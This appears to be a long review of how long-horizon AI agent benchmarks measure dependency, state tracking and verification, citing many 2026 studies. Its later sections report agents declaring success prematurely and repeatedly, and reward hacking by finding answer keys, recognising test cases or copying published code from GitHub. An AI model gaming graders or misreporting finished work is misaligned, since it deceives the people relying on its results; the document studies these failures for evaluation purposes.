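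In many failures at 1M, the agent simply stopped early. Of the failed runs that ended with a final answer and had complete measurements, 54% had met less than a quarter of their goals with more than half of their tool calls left. At 64K, the figure was 2.4%. In one document task, GPT-5.6 Sol published 11 of 81 pages, used a tenth of its allowance and twice confirmed its decision to finish. On 50 of the finance tasks, the same model succeeded 18% of the time in the benchmark's harness and 84% in OpenAI's Codex. The two harnesses differ in both tool interface and context handling, so the comparison can't separate those effects, but it shows that scores from one harness can't establish how difficult a dependency graph is.

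The main results also don't separate the effects of workload and coordination, because tasks in the larger bands have more pieces of work and usually more levels. Comparing environments within the 1M band helps a little to separate them. In the table, levels are stages, waves or rounds of work, depending on the environment, and success rates are averages over the five models.

| Environment | Pieces of work | Levels | Operations in the reference run | Task success |
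|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 52–105 pages | 18–35 | 681–1,083 | 47% |
| Social media | 90–111 posts | 10–13 | 1,055–1,306 | 51% |
| Finance | 480–1,152 work packages | 24 | 2,221–5,092 | 12% |
| Factory | 140–272 orders | 4–5 | 1,214–2,373 | 0% |
| Research | 365–395 source works | 5–6 | 3,498–3,850 | 0% |

The document tasks grow almost entirely in depth, with about three pages per level at every size. Grok completed all 150 of them. Liu and colleagues explain that each level repeats the same procedure, so a longer chain doesn't make the individual decisions harder. The factory tasks grow mainly in width, from six or seven orders per level to dozens, and the orders compete for equipment and materials. Every model's success rate fell to zero on the factory tasks. So a deep chain of routine steps can be easier than a shallower task with many interacting parts.

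However, the environments have different rules, and the document tasks also need the fewest operations, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of width. Researchers could isolate it with the generators, which have separate settings for the amount of work and the pattern of dependencies. For example, they could keep a document task at 60 pages and change only its depth, from 5 levels to 20 or 60. If success fell with depth while the number of operations stayed the same, the longer chains would be the cause.

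## Grounding in the state of the environment

Grounding is the agreement between what an agent believes about its environment and the environment's actual state. Memory is only the retention of what the agent has seen, inferred or written down. An agent with perfect memory can still be poorly grounded, because what it remembers may have stopped being true or may never have been true. For example, an agent calculating monthly balances can do every step correctly and still end up wrong if somebody posts a late payment to March after the agent has moved on to June. It remembers the March balance it saw, but that balance is out of date. The agent that renamed its own account had a belief that was never true. It kept waiting for a reply from Alex Turner after writing to somebody else.

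### Memory without grounding

Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, tested small open models on a task where memory alone isn't enough. The model has to archive some log files without touching any that are locked. Occasionally, a background job switches the lock on a random file and announces which file it switched, but not whether it is now locked. The whole history stays in the prompt, so the model can always work out the current state. About 2% of Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete a file targeted a locked file when it reasoned before each command, compared with 23% when it answered directly.

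In 75 cases, the job had just locked a file that the model had earlier correctly noted as unlocked. Without fresh reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 31 of these cases when the prompt included its earlier notes, but in only 10 when the notes were missing. With the notes included, fresh reasoning reduced the errors from 31 to 21. In all 21, the same file had switched between locked and unlocked at least once before, and the model seems to have confused the new announcement with an old one. Numbering the announcements halved these errors in a rerun, from 26 to 13.

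The mathematics of decision-making under uncertainty has a standard way to express the difference, which *Beyond Memory* applies to agents:

*b*ₜ(*s*) = P(*s*ₜ = *s* | *h*ₜ)

Here *h*ₜ is the history up to step *t*, and the belief *b*ₜ is the probability it implies for each possible current state *s*. A harness can store *h*ₜ perfectly and still leave the model to work out *b*ₜ. Suppose a shared record has a 1% chance of changing at each step and never changes back. If the model correctly noted the record's contents 50 steps ago, the probability that the note is still correct is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%, even if the harness has stored the note perfectly.

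Results in *Evaluating Memory Structure in LLM Agents* (2026) are consistent with this. With GPT-4o mini, a system that fetched the five most relevant stored entries scored 86% when nothing had changed, 43% after one relevant change and 0% after five. An agent that kept its own notes and was given a hint about how to organise them scored 86% with no changes and 100% after five. The samples are tiny (every percentage is a multiple of one seventh), so only the broad pattern means much.

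Keeping the state outside the text can make tracking much easier. Agents in *CaveAgent* (2026) store it in the variables of a running program, and the best models handled 25 variables at once without a mistake. But this works only while the variables match the environment. For example, a variable holding the March balance won't change when a colleague posts a payment.

### What an agent has to track

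An agent must discover some facts, such as which drawer holds a key, and some rules about how the environment responds to actions. *EvoBelief* (2026) gives an agent separate records for the two. It clears the facts at the end of each task but keeps the rules, because they should still hold in the next task.

Other facts change because of what the agent does. Deleting a row from a spreadsheet moves every later row up, so an agent that still uses the old row numbers will delete the wrong row next. In principle the agent can work out such changes without looking again, since it caused them.

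An agent has to be told about changes it did not make, or check for them itself. The benchmark in *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026) includes changes to rules, permissions, available resources, the location of information, and the tools that can complete an operation.

How soon the environment exposes a wrong belief also matters. An agent that tries to open a locked file gets an error immediately, whereas a payment at last month's exchange rate may go unnoticed until an audit. Song and Cai (2026), in *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, measured this delay by comparing an agent's written record of three simulated environments with the true state at every step. In 71% to 78% of the failed runs they examined near the point where success collapsed, the record had become mostly wrong before the agent's first invalid action, typically two steps before. In nearly all the others,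 both happened at the same step. The delay was short partly because these simulators check whether every action is possible, whereas a spreadsheet accepts a wrong number without showing an error.

### The task-state horizon

Wang and Li (2026), in *Compiling and Benchmarking Task-State Horizons for Embodied Agents*, propose a measure of this demand for agents that direct robots. Putting a lipstick in a bag is easy if the lipstick is on the table. If it is in one of several drawers, or somebody may move it halfway through, the robot has more to keep track of. Their task-state horizon is the span of relevant changes in the world that an agent must track, and it has three parts:

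*H* = (*H*maintain, *H*explore, *H*update)

- ***H*maintain** is the largest number of steps between seeing a fact and the last decision that depends on it, counting only facts the agent can no longer see when it needs them.
- ***H*explore** is the largest number of actions, such as opening a cupboard, that it takes to reveal any one needed fact.
- ***H*update** is the number of needed facts that outside events make false.

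All three refer to the shortest solution, which is computed by a planner with full knowledge of the scene. Suppose that in this solution the robot first opens a cupboard and moves a box to reach a plate, which also reveals a mug. The robot then takes the plate to another room and goes back for the mug at step 14. It saw the mug at step 2, so *H* is (12, 2, 0). If somebody moves the mug in the meantime, the last number becomes 1.

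The measure leaves out some of the difficulty. The planner has every object's location, so *H*explore is the same whether a lipstick is in one of two closed drawers or one of ten. A robot that opened drawers at random would need 1.5 attempts on average with two drawers and 5.5 with ten. *H*update excludes changes the robot makes itself, and no part of *H* measures how soon the robot discovers that a belief is wrong.

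Wang and Li's software, RoboGraph, compiles tasks with a chosen horizon. It represents a scene as a graph whose nodes are rooms, furniture and objects, and whose links are relations such as "inside", "on" or "blocks the view of". A goal is a statement about this graph, for example that the red pen is inside the pencil case and the case is closed. Each action has conditions and effects, so opening a drawer requires a closed drawer within reach and leaves it open. Before every move, RoboGraph shows the agent only what is in sight. In one task, opening the top drawer reveals a concealer but hides another open drawer. RoboGraph can also schedule outside events based on progress in the task rather than the step number, so that slow and fast agents meet them at comparable points.

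The resulting benchmark has 84 scenes, 57 on a tabletop and 27 in larger indoor spaces. Each scene has one plain version and six versions with an outside event, which makes 588 episodes. For instance, an action may fail, a finished placement may come undone, or a needed object may disappear behind another. The shortest solutions average about 22 actions, and agents may take up to 100. Wang and Li tested 15 models, six of which appear below.

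| Model | Success, tabletop | Success, indoor | Actions that were possible, tabletop | Needless repeats, tabletop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78.4% | 82.5% | 97.4% | 12.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.7% | 42.3% | 94.1% | 13.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56.6% | 80.4% | 89.2% | 24.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 49.1% | 23.3% | 94.0% | 19.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 23.1% | 41.8% | 93.6% | 47.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 9.3% | 9.0% | 81.6% | 51.6% |

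The stronger models found it fairly easy to choose an action that the current state allowed, but harder to keep track of what they had already done. Nearly half of GPT-5.4's tabletop actions needlessly repeated earlier ones, and it reached the 100-step limit in more than half of its tabletop runs. Wang and Li treat such repetition as a sign that a model maintains state badly. Their harness is probably part of the cause, because it gives the model only the current view and its last 16 actions with their outcomes. A robot that saw a mug at step 2 and then left the room has no record of where the mug was. The same models might do considerably better if they could keep notes.

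Among the outside events, hiding an object lowered average success the most, by 10.4 percentage points on tabletops and 4.4 indoors. The event occurred in only 61% of the tabletop runs meant to include it and 27% of the indoor ones. If it had no effect on the other runs, it lowered success by about 17 points in the runs where it occurred, in both settings. But hiding an object also gave the robot extra work, since it had to move or open something to get the object back. The other events changed average success by less than 5 points, though several of the 15 models almost never succeeded anyway, so their success rates could not fall much.

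### Does a longer horizon make a task harder?

Nobody has yet shown that difficulty rises with the task-state horizon when the number of actions stays the same. Wang and Li report that success correlates more strongly with their state-management measures than with the length of the shortest solution. However, those measures describe what the agents did, such as how often they repeated themselves, not the task's horizon. An agent stuck for any reason will repeat itself, so the correlation is nearly guaranteed.

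Their results for individual scenes do show that length leaves much of the variation in success unexplained. Eight of the dining-table scenes have a shortest solution of 19 actions and nine subgoals, yet average success ranges from 9.5% to 36.2%. Each average covers 105 runs, so chance is unlikely to account for the whole range. The task-state horizon might explain the differences, but so might an awkward layout, and Wang and Li don't give the horizon of each scene. Using RoboGraph to generate scenes with the same shortest-solution length but different values of *H* could settle the question.

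### Giving an agent perfect knowledge

Another way to measure how much grounding matters is to do it for the agent and see how much performance improves. *LUMINA* (Rakhsha, Hehn et al., 2026) did this with three simple games in which a program can calculate both the true state and the best next move.

In ListWorld, the agent removes unwanted items from a list by position, counting from 0 and working from left to right. Suppose the list is a, b, c, d, e and the agent has to remove b and d. When it removes b, at position 1, d moves from position 3 to position 2. An agent that still relies on the original list will then remove item 3, which is now e, and it cannot recover because it can't go back for d. In TreeWorld, the agent searches a branching structure for a value by asking for the children of one node at a time. In GridWorld, it crosses a grid to a target while avoiding holes.

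The agents could receive three kinds of help from an oracle, a program that is always right. The planning oracle describes a next subtask on an optimal route. The state oracle describes the current state. The third kind of help replaces the whole history with that description, so it requires the state oracle. This gives six combinations, including no help.

Most combinations helped, but which kind of help worked best depended on the game. Replacing the history helped most in ListWorld, where the original list and the earlier removals can mislead the agent. The state oracle helped most in TreeWorld, where the agent has to remember which branches it hasn't searched. The oracle helped little in GridWorld, where planning helped and removing the history hurt performance.

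Results also differed by model size. Rakhsha and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and chose task lengths at which each model succeeded about 30% of the time in ListWorld and TreeWorld, and about 75% in GridWorld. Shortening the history helped the two smaller models and hurt the two larger ones. The state oracle helped the larger models more, but this may be because their tasks were longer rather than because of their size.

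More than 60% of individual moves were among the best available, even in settings where success was close to zero. This is expected when a single mistake ruins the task, as in ListWorld, because an agent with a 60% chance of getting each move right would get ten in a row right only about 0.6% of the time (0.6¹⁰).

The oracle method can show that a piece of information helps a given model in a given game. It can't show how much of the failure is due to each skill, because the gain from fixing one skill depends on whether the others have already been fixed. Suppose an agent needs both the right state and the right plan to succeed, and gets each right half the time, independently. It succeeds 25% of the time. An oracle for either one raises this to 50%, and oracles for both raise it to 100%. The same oracle therefore adds 25 percentage points if it is introduced first and 50 if it is introduced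 second.

The planning oracle also needs the true state to pick a good subtask, so some of its benefit comes from better grounding. A small gain from the state oracle doesn't prove that the model was already tracking the state well, since the model may be unable to use what the oracle provides. Mouseli and Moayedi found that an accurate table of every file's lock and location helped the model less than its own reasoning did.

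### Discovering hidden rules

Unlike in those games, the agent in *UltraHorizon* doesn't know the rules at the start, and its whole task is to find them. On the grid, for example, an agent that steps on an A gains 2 points if the total number of steps is divisible by three and loses 1 point otherwise. An agent that reports "sometimes +2, sometimes −1" gets no credit, because it has to identify the condition. It can submit its answer only once, so it may not learn from the environment that its theory is wrong while it can still fix it.

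Thirty-three people tried the tasks with the same tools as the agents and scored an average of 26.5 out of 100. The best of the five models, all from 2024 and 2025, scored 14.3. People averaged 25.9 on the grid, 24.3 on the letter sequences and 47.5 on the alien genetics. The unweighted average of these three scores is 32.6, so most participants presumably played one of the first two. If the models' score weights the three environments equally, the gap between people and the best model is larger than 12.2 points. The tasks were hard for people too, and newer models may have closed the gap.

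The researchers sorted the agents' failures into eight types and traced them to "in-context locking", in which an agent clings to an early assumption or habit, and to gaps in basic abilities such as planning, logic or memory. They attribute repetitive looping to locking alone. Incoherent plans, poor memory, badly controlled experiments and a wrong model of the environment come only from ability gaps. Stopping too early, misusing tools and repeating errors can come from either.

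One run by DeepSeek-V3 in the genetics laboratory is an example of locking. The agent crossed a blue organism with a white one, got blue and white offspring, and noted that this confirmed "incomplete dominance or co-dominance". It then ran much the same cross four more times and recorded this mistaken conclusion in nearly the same note each time. Blue is in fact completely dominant over white. A blue parent that carries a hidden white gene produces the same mixture of offspring, so none of these crosses could distinguish between the two theories.

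The case is convincing, but the general evidence for locking is weaker. The researchers cite the fact that GLM-4.5's output became more predictable as runs went on, but this would also happen if the model had correctly learned what to expect or if its notes followed a template. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the models under test, labelled the runs from which the failure types were counted. The two causes are best treated as a reasonable interpretation of the runs. To test for locking, one could give an agent a false early conclusion in some runs and not in others, then count how many experiments the agent needs to abandon that conclusion.

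### How to report the demand

No single number can describe how much grounding a task requires, because the parts make different demands. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* offers a good model for outside changes. Its 352 tasks come in sequences of 16 to 32, and each sequence contains between one and three changes to the environment. The paper gives their kind and timing, with the first change always falling between the 5th and 13th task. A fuller report would cover the following:

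| Part of the demand | What a benchmark could report |
|---|---|
| Discovery | The hidden facts and rules, and the average number of actions needed to find them without knowing where to look |
| Changes by the agent | The number of facts that the reference solution changes and later relies on |
| Changes from outside | Their number, kind and timing, and the score on the same task without them |
| Exposure | The number of steps between a belief becoming false and the first observation that contradicts it |
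| Harness | The earlier observations, notes or state records that the agent receives |

The score on the unchanged version of a task is especially useful. *DynaWeave* (2026) creates pairs of changed and unchanged tasks automatically by adding events to existing static tasks, while keeping the tools and rules the same. But the changed version usually takes more actions, as it did when RoboGraph hid an object. A benchmark should therefore also report the length of the shortest solution for both versions. Otherwise, a drop in score caused by the extra actions will look like a failure of grounding.

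### Grounding and dependency

Grounding overlaps with dependency, but neither determines the other. The twelve monthly balances have a dependency depth of 12, although each needs only the previous one. If the agent checking twelve invoices first looks up an exchange rate, the depth is only 2, but the rate has to stay correct through all twelve checks. If the rate changes after the sixth invoice, the dependency graph doesn't show the change, because no step of the task caused it. Discovery is harder to separate from dependency, because every hidden fact adds a step that reveals it, and any step that uses the fact must come after that one.

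Song and Cai come closest to testing separately how performance depends on the number of things an agent has to track and the number of conditions attached to its actions. They ran each combination 100 times. In a puzzle about moving objects between rooms, the number of things to track mattered most. Claude Haiku 4.5 always succeeded with the fewest things to track and never succeeded with 20 or more, however few conditions there were. In a navigation game with keys and switches, increasing either number made the task harder. In a game of linked tool calls, extra conditions lowered the success rate even with the fewest things to track.

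The puzzle results need some caution. Song and Cai chose the puzzle for their main experiments partly because success had dropped sharply in a pilot, and they limited every run to 40 steps. If larger puzzles need more moves, some agents may have run out of steps rather than lost track of the puzzle's state. The difference between the games still makes sense. Objects in a room exist whether or not the agent has acted, so a designer can add more of them without adding dependencies. In the tool game, the agent has to track the outputs of earlier calls, so tracking them and following the chain of dependencies are largely the same task.

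## How and when success can be checked

A report with a wrong conclusion looks much like one with a right conclusion, so the person who asked for it may not discover the mistake for a month, or ever. How soon and how reliably someone can check the work matters in two ways on long tasks. Feedback during the run changes what the agent achieves, because the agent can fix only the mistakes that are detected. Grading after the run changes only what researchers record about the work. "Verification" can mean either, and a task may allow plenty of one but very little of the other.

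### Two eight-hour tasks

Two hypothetical tasks would each involve 20 decisions and take a newcomer eight hours, which makes them equally long by human time. In the first, an agent repairs a program that reads invoices, and a test suite shows within a minute which invoices the program still misreads. In the second, the agent writes a training course for new staff, and the company judges the course six weeks later by how many mistakes those staff make.

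Suppose that in both tasks the agent has a 90% chance of getting a decision right each time it tries, and that all 20 decisions have to be right. With the course, it gets one try at each decision and succeeds 0.9²⁰ ≈ 12% of the time. With the program, the tests reveal every wrong decision and the agent gets one more try at it. This raises its accuracy per decision to 99% and its success rate to 0.99²⁰ ≈ 82%. If the tests caught only half of the wrong decisions, it would succeed 32% of the time.

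The grader then adds errors of its own. Let *p* be the true success rate, *a* the share of good work that the grader fails and *b* the share of bad work that it passes. The measured success rate is

*q* = *p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*b*

A good test suite keeps *a* and *b* close to zero, so the agent's measured success rate on the program stays at about 82%. The course is harder to judge, because how many mistakes new staff make depends on a lot besides their training. If a fifth of the bad courses are judged good and a fifth of the good ones are judged bad, a true success rate of 12% is measured as 27%. Testing the agent on hundreds of courses would narrow the margin of error around 27% but would not bring the figure closer to 12%. Each result would also take six weeks and a new group of staff.

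### Messiness in METR's 2025 paper

METR's tasks are much more like the invoice program than the training course. To estimate how much this matters, Kwa and colleagues counted how many of 16 "messiness factors" each HCAST and RE-Bench task had. Some factors concern checking, such as whether the agent has no ready way to verify its work. Others concern the environment, such as whether it changes on its own or a mistake can be permanent.

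The tasks averaged 3.2 messiness points, and none had more than 8. Writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15, by the study's estimate. Each extra messiness point lowered agents' success rate by about 8 percentage points relative to what task length predicted. But agents had improved at a similar pace on messier and tidier tasks.

Extending the 8-point drop per factor to research papers would be a mistake. From a 50% success rate, a straight line at that slope reaches zero after about six more factors, so the linear trend must stop holding somewhere outside the range of the data. The total score also doesn't isolate the effect of poor feedback, because a task with nothing to check against can have the same score as one with a changing environment.

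### Passing the tests and being usable

A cleaner way to study grading is to grade the same work by two methods. METR's *Research Update* (2025) did this with 18 real tasks from two large open-source software projects. The tasks had taken the projects' maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours, with an average of 1.3 hours. The agent ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model of early 2025. For algorithmic grading, METR ran tests that the human author of the same change had written and that the agent never saw. For holistic grading, a person read the submission and decided whether the project could adopt ("merge") it without substantial further work.

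The agent passed the tests in 38% of its runs, with a 95% confidence interval of 19 points either way. METR's time-horizon curve for the model, with a horizon of 59 minutes and a slope of about 1, predicts a similar rate of 43% for a task of 1.3 hours. But when METR reviewed 15 submissions by hand, it found none fit to merge, including the four that had passed every test.

| Problem | Submissions that failed the tests (11) | Submissions that passed (4) |
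|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or substandard | 89% | 75% |
| Errors of formatting or typing | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

Passing the tests did not indicate how well a submission did in any row below the first, although four submissions are too few to conclude much from. Even in the first row, one of the four had a fault in its core function that the tests missed. Algorithmic grading counted it as a success, and the agent had done nothing dishonest to get that result.

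METR also estimated how long a person would need to make each submission mergeable. The average was 42 minutes overall and 26 minutes for the four that had passed, which implies about 48 minutes for the eleven that had failed. The whole job took a maintainer 1.3 hours on average, so even the failed submissions seem to have saved some work. Repair time is in some ways a better measure than either grade, because it reflects the work left for the person who delegated the task. The estimates are rough, though, since METR made them by comparing each submission with the human version, without input from the original authors.

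The true success rate could be above zero despite the score of 0 out of 15. An agent that produced mergeable work 18% of the time would still fail 15 times in a row about once in 20. The two projects are also large and mature, with stricter standards than much other software, and METR used a basic harness. The percentages come from a model that is now very old, but the grader's effect carries over to newer ones. Changing only the grader moved the score from around 38% to near zero.

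In METR's randomized trial on work from the same projects, experienced developers took longer when they could use AI, although many of their tasks were about as long as the AI models' time horizons. METR suggests that code that passes its tests but needs another half-hour of work could help explain this result.

### Tasks that need judgement

Much stronger models show the same contrast. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that every public model METR had tested before had failed. On a more open-ended research task, however, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information mattered most. An agent repairing a program is given a measure of success, but a researcher has to choose one, and a bad choice can spoil weeks of otherwise competent work.

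METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks in September, two of which show how differently success can be judged. One was a restricted version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible, which is scored by training time. The other was Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, which tests conceptual reasoning using a set of rated arguments. A program can't check whether an argument is good, so the ratings serve as the answer key.

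The November update by Kinniment and colleagues included two of these judgement-heavy tasks. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newer models such as Opus 5.5 reached what METR calls "borderline above the bar", while models from a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". According to Newsroom America, however, METR's staff did not consider any of the designs useful. If both are right, the bar must be lower than being useful to METR. In the other task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

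The human comparison differs between the two tasks. For the arguments, people did the same task as the models and did it better. For the evaluations, the models had to satisfy people who design AI evaluations professionally. Most skilled programmers might also fail that test, so it shows only that the models fall short of specialists.

Disagreement among the raters also limits how well anyone can score on a task like the philosophical arguments. If two people's ratings correlate at 0.5, then even a model that gave each argument the average rating of a very large group would correlate with a single rater at only √0.5, or about 0.71. A score of 0.6 would be close to the maximum even though it looks mediocre, so a human baseline is more informative than a raw score. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish.

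Part of the gap probably comes from training. Reinforcement learning improves a model by rewarding successful attempts, and a company can give millions of these rewards cheaply if a program can judge success. Epoch AI examined several measures of AI progress and found acceleration in three, concentrated in programming and mathematics. AI companies have explicitly targeted both fields, and correctness in both is easy to check automatically. Epoch AI warns that progress on harder-to-check work may not have sped up in the same way. An easily checked task can therefore be easier for an agent both because the agent gets feedback while it works and because its model has had far more training on similar tasks.

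If this is right, time horizons from automatically scored tasks will tend to overstate performance on other tasks, and some evidence from companies points that way. OpenAI reported in November that its models do worse on real tasks set by its employees than on the more easily checked tasks in METR's original suite. But the employees' tasks are also messier in other respects, and people disagree about how to interpret the difference.

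### Partial credit in Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench

METR's scoring gives a run that fails at the last hurdle the same zero as a run that achieves nothing. The longer a task is, the more this throws away. Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, released in July 2026, grades the parts of each of its 46 tasks separately. When the run ends, a program gives each subtask *k* a score *r*ₖ between 0 and 1, and the reward for the task is the weighted average:

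*R* = Σ *w*ₖ*r*ₖ / Σ *w*ₖ

The weights *w*ₖ are equal unless the final goal should count for more. Some subtasks are scored all or nothing, such as whether a service responds, while others can earn partial credit. For example, an agent reproducing a published figure gets full credit within a set tolerance and less as its error grows. Li and colleagues count a task as solved if *R* is at least 0.95. With ten equally weighted subtasks, an agent that completes nine and gets half credit on the tenth scores 0.95 and passes, while one that completes nine and skips the tenth scores 0.9 and fails.

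In most tasks, the agent receives a broken project and has to repair it. It can run public checks for quick feedback, but these cover only file formats and a few simple examples. Most of the reward depends on hidden cases with harder inputs, such as missing values or rotated images, so an agent can pass every public check and still fail many hidden cases.

The best of the 17 models, Grok 4.5, solved 28.3% of the tasks, and the average was 6.4%. If a pass required a perfect score, Grok 4.5 would have solved 19.6%, the average would have been 3.2%, and ten models would have solved nothing. Of all 782 runs, 50 passed, 241 made almost no progress (*R* below 0.05) and 491 were in between. A pass mark can hide high partial scores. Kimi K2.6 solved no tasks but scored 0.94 on one and 0.90 on another, so a threshold of 0.9 would have given it two passes.

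Partial credit separates models that would tie at zero under all-or-nothing scoring, but it is much less clear what a reward of 0.5 means for a user. The subtasks can differ greatly in size, benchmark designers choose the weights, and a half-finished software migration may leave the user worse off than no migration. METR's repair times are at least measured in units of time, which have meaning outside the benchmark.

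The low pass rates are also partly deliberate. Li and colleagues ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on the tasks and adjusted them until they were hard but still solvable in principle, keeping 46 of 120 candidates. A pass rate of 6.4% therefore doesn't measure how often agents fail at long terminal work in general. The comparison between models is more useful, though tuning the tasks against DeepSeek V4 Pro may have put it at a disadvantage.

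### Running out of time and stopping too soon

Most of the unsolved runs hit the 90-minute limit, and partial credit shows that they were mostly far from finished. Their average reward was between 0.10 and 0.35, depending on the model. Li and colleagues conclude that agents can carry out many correct actions in sequence but can't produce a finished result in time.

In another 124 runs (19% of the classified unsolved runs), the agent stopped on its own. Models differed widely in how much they had done by then. Kimi K2.7 Code had earned an average reward of 0.51 when it stopped early, compared with 0.11 for the older Kimi K2.6.

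Li and colleagues found 14 "false finishes", which they define as early exits with a reward of at least 0.75. They treat these as evidence that agents overestimate how complete their work is and check it too little. That is plausible, but seven of the 14 came from a single legal task, on which seven different models stopped with rewards between 0.80 and 0.87 and about 20 minutes left. Since these models all stopped at nearly the same point, the instructions may not have made clear what the hidden grader would check. The other seven cases are better evidence of overconfidence, but they are a small sample.

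### Version 2.0

*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li et al., 2026) doubled the time limit to three hours and ran the grader every 30 minutes as well as at the end. It also fixed faults in the original tasks and grading software, and added 31 tasks, for a total of 77. Thirty of the new tasks are reconstruction tasks, in which the agent sees an unknown program's output in six cases, such as simulated sound in a room, and has to write a program that behaves the same way. Success depends on how the agent's program does on three other cases, which the agent never sees.

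OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved the most tasks, 37 of 77 (48.1%), ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol with 32 (41.6%) and Kimi K3 with 17 (22.1%). Its lead comes entirely from the new tasks:

| Model | Reconstruction tasks solved | Mean reward | Other tasks solved | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 24 of 30 | 0.93 | 13 of 47 | 0.54 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18 of 30 | 0.84 | 14 of 47 | 0.57 |

GPT-5.6 Sol solved 7 of the 46 original tasks in the first version and 14 of nearly the same set in the second. Because the model was the same, most of the difference must come from the longer limit, the repaired tasks and the new rules for ending a run. Pass rates on this benchmark clearly need to be reported with the version number.

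On the reconstruction tasks, the average score across models is 0.22 with all-or-nothing grading and 0.65 on a scale with six stages of progress. Li and colleagues take this gap to show that pass/fail grading counts hours of useful progress as total failure. Pass/fail grading does discard information, but the size of the gap depends on how much credit the scale gives early stages, and an average of 0.65 does not mean that agents did 65% of the work.

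The checkpoints are probably the more valuable addition, because they show how much the result depends on when a run is graded. Half of the successful runs needed more than 57 minutes, and 21% of the solutions came after two hours. With a one-hour limit, Tencent's hy4 would have ranked ninth instead of fourth, since it took an average of 141 seconds per step. (Li and colleagues are also at Tencent.) In 65 runs, the final reward was more than 0.05 lower than at 30 or 60 minutes, mainly in games and puzzles, where a later move can undo an earlier gain.

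Version 2.0 also handles premature stopping differently. When an agent declares that it has finished, the harness runs the grader and makes the agent continue if the work doesn't pass. The agent therefore gets feedback during the run, though it learns only that something is still wrong. It also gets another chance after announcing success too early, which it would not get in real use if an employer had already sent the work to a client.

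The fastest models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, typically first declared success after 7 and 8 minutes, and in runs they never solved they declared it an average of 24 and 17 times. Across all models, 92% of declarations came from runs that never passed. This percentage exaggerates the problem because one unsolved run can contribute dozens of declarations. For example, GPT-6 Astra would have made about 960 false declarations on its 40 unsolved tasks. If it made one true declaration on each of the 37 tasks it solved, 96% of its declarations would come from unsolved runs, even though it solved almost half of the tasks. After its first rejection, an agent also has reason to use declarations as tests, since they carry no penalty. The time of the first declaration is therefore better evidence of overconfidence, and 7 minutes is very early in a three-hour task.

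### False passes

In all of these runs the agent was at least attempting the task, but an agent can also pass by reward hacking, for instance by finding the answer key or writing code that recognises the test cases. These false passes inflate the score. The formula for *q* shows why this error matters most on long tasks. Suppose the grader passes all good work and 3% of bad work. An agent that truly solves 80% of short tasks will have a measured rate of 80.6%, which is a negligible error. If it truly solves 5% of long tasks, its measured rate will be 7.9%, and more than a third of its passes will be false. Time-horizon estimates rely heavily on those few successes at the long end.

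Hiding the tests removes the simplest way to cheat, but agents can still find others. In METR's comparison of tests with human review, the agent never saw the tests, but the projects were public, and in several runs it found the human author's finished code on GitHub. METR excluded those runs, then read all the other runs on the same tasks and found a few more in which the agent had done this.

A model's private reasoning can help METR screen runs for reward hacks, because it sometimes contains the plan to cheat. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) records that an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning detected many cases of cheating. This works only if the model's developer provides the reasoning and the model writes down its plan.

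Reviewers who find a cheating run must decide how to treat it, and that decision can affect the result more than anything else in the analysis. For example, 100 runs on eight-hour tasks might include 40 honest passes, 15 passes by cheating and 45 failures. The last column gives the 50% horizon that fits each success rate, calculated from METR's curve with a slope of 0.6.

| Treatment of the 15 runs | Success rate | 50% horizon |
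|---|---|---|
| Count them as passes | 55% | 11.2 hours |
| Leave them out | 47% | 6.6 hours |
| Close the loophole and rerun them, with 5 honest passes | 45% | 5.7 hours |
| Count them as failures | 40% | 4.1 hours |

These numbers are invented, but METR (2026) encountered the problem in practice. It began measuring the horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol in June and reported that the result depended heavily on how it detected and treated apparent cheating.

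A cheating run is a failure for somebody deciding whether to delegate work, because the work isn't done, but it is closer to a missing result for somebody measuring capability, since a model that took a shortcut might also have managed the task honestly. Leaving such runs out is still risky, because agents may well cheat most on the tasks they can't do, and the remaining sample would then be too easy. Rerunning them without the loophole is the best way to measure capability, provided the agent doesn't find another one. Reporting the horizon under at least two treatments of cheating would take no extra work and would show readers how much the result depends on the treatment chosen.

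For version 2.0 of their benchmark, Li and colleagues separated the grader from the agent's processes, checked successful runs for access to hidden grading files and replaced affected results with clean reruns. Checking only successful runs is enough to protect the pass rate, because a run that cheats and still fails doesn't add to it, but cheating can still inflate the mean reward. If an agent used a hidden file to raise its reward from 0.2 to 0.6 and still failed, its model's average would rise and the run would never be checked.

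## Planning, execution and repair

Detecting a mistake during a run helps only if the agent then corrects it, and the basic agent loop doesn't require this correction. Some newer harnesses build checking and repair into the loop.

### The loop as an algorithm

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *LongHorizon-Harness*, released in August, describe a harness whose rules are explicit enough to write as a short algorithm:

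```
state = the task's requirements, all marked "pending"
repeat up to 25 times:
    if the evidence confirms every requirement:     stop (DONE)
    if progress needs the user's help:              stop (ASK)
    if no permitted action would help:              stop (BLOCKED)
    plan one subtask from the task and the state
    carry out the subtask
    inspect the environment without changing it
    if the evidence confirms a requirement:         mark it "completed"
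    otherwise:                                      note what is still wrong
stop (OUT OF ROUNDS)
```

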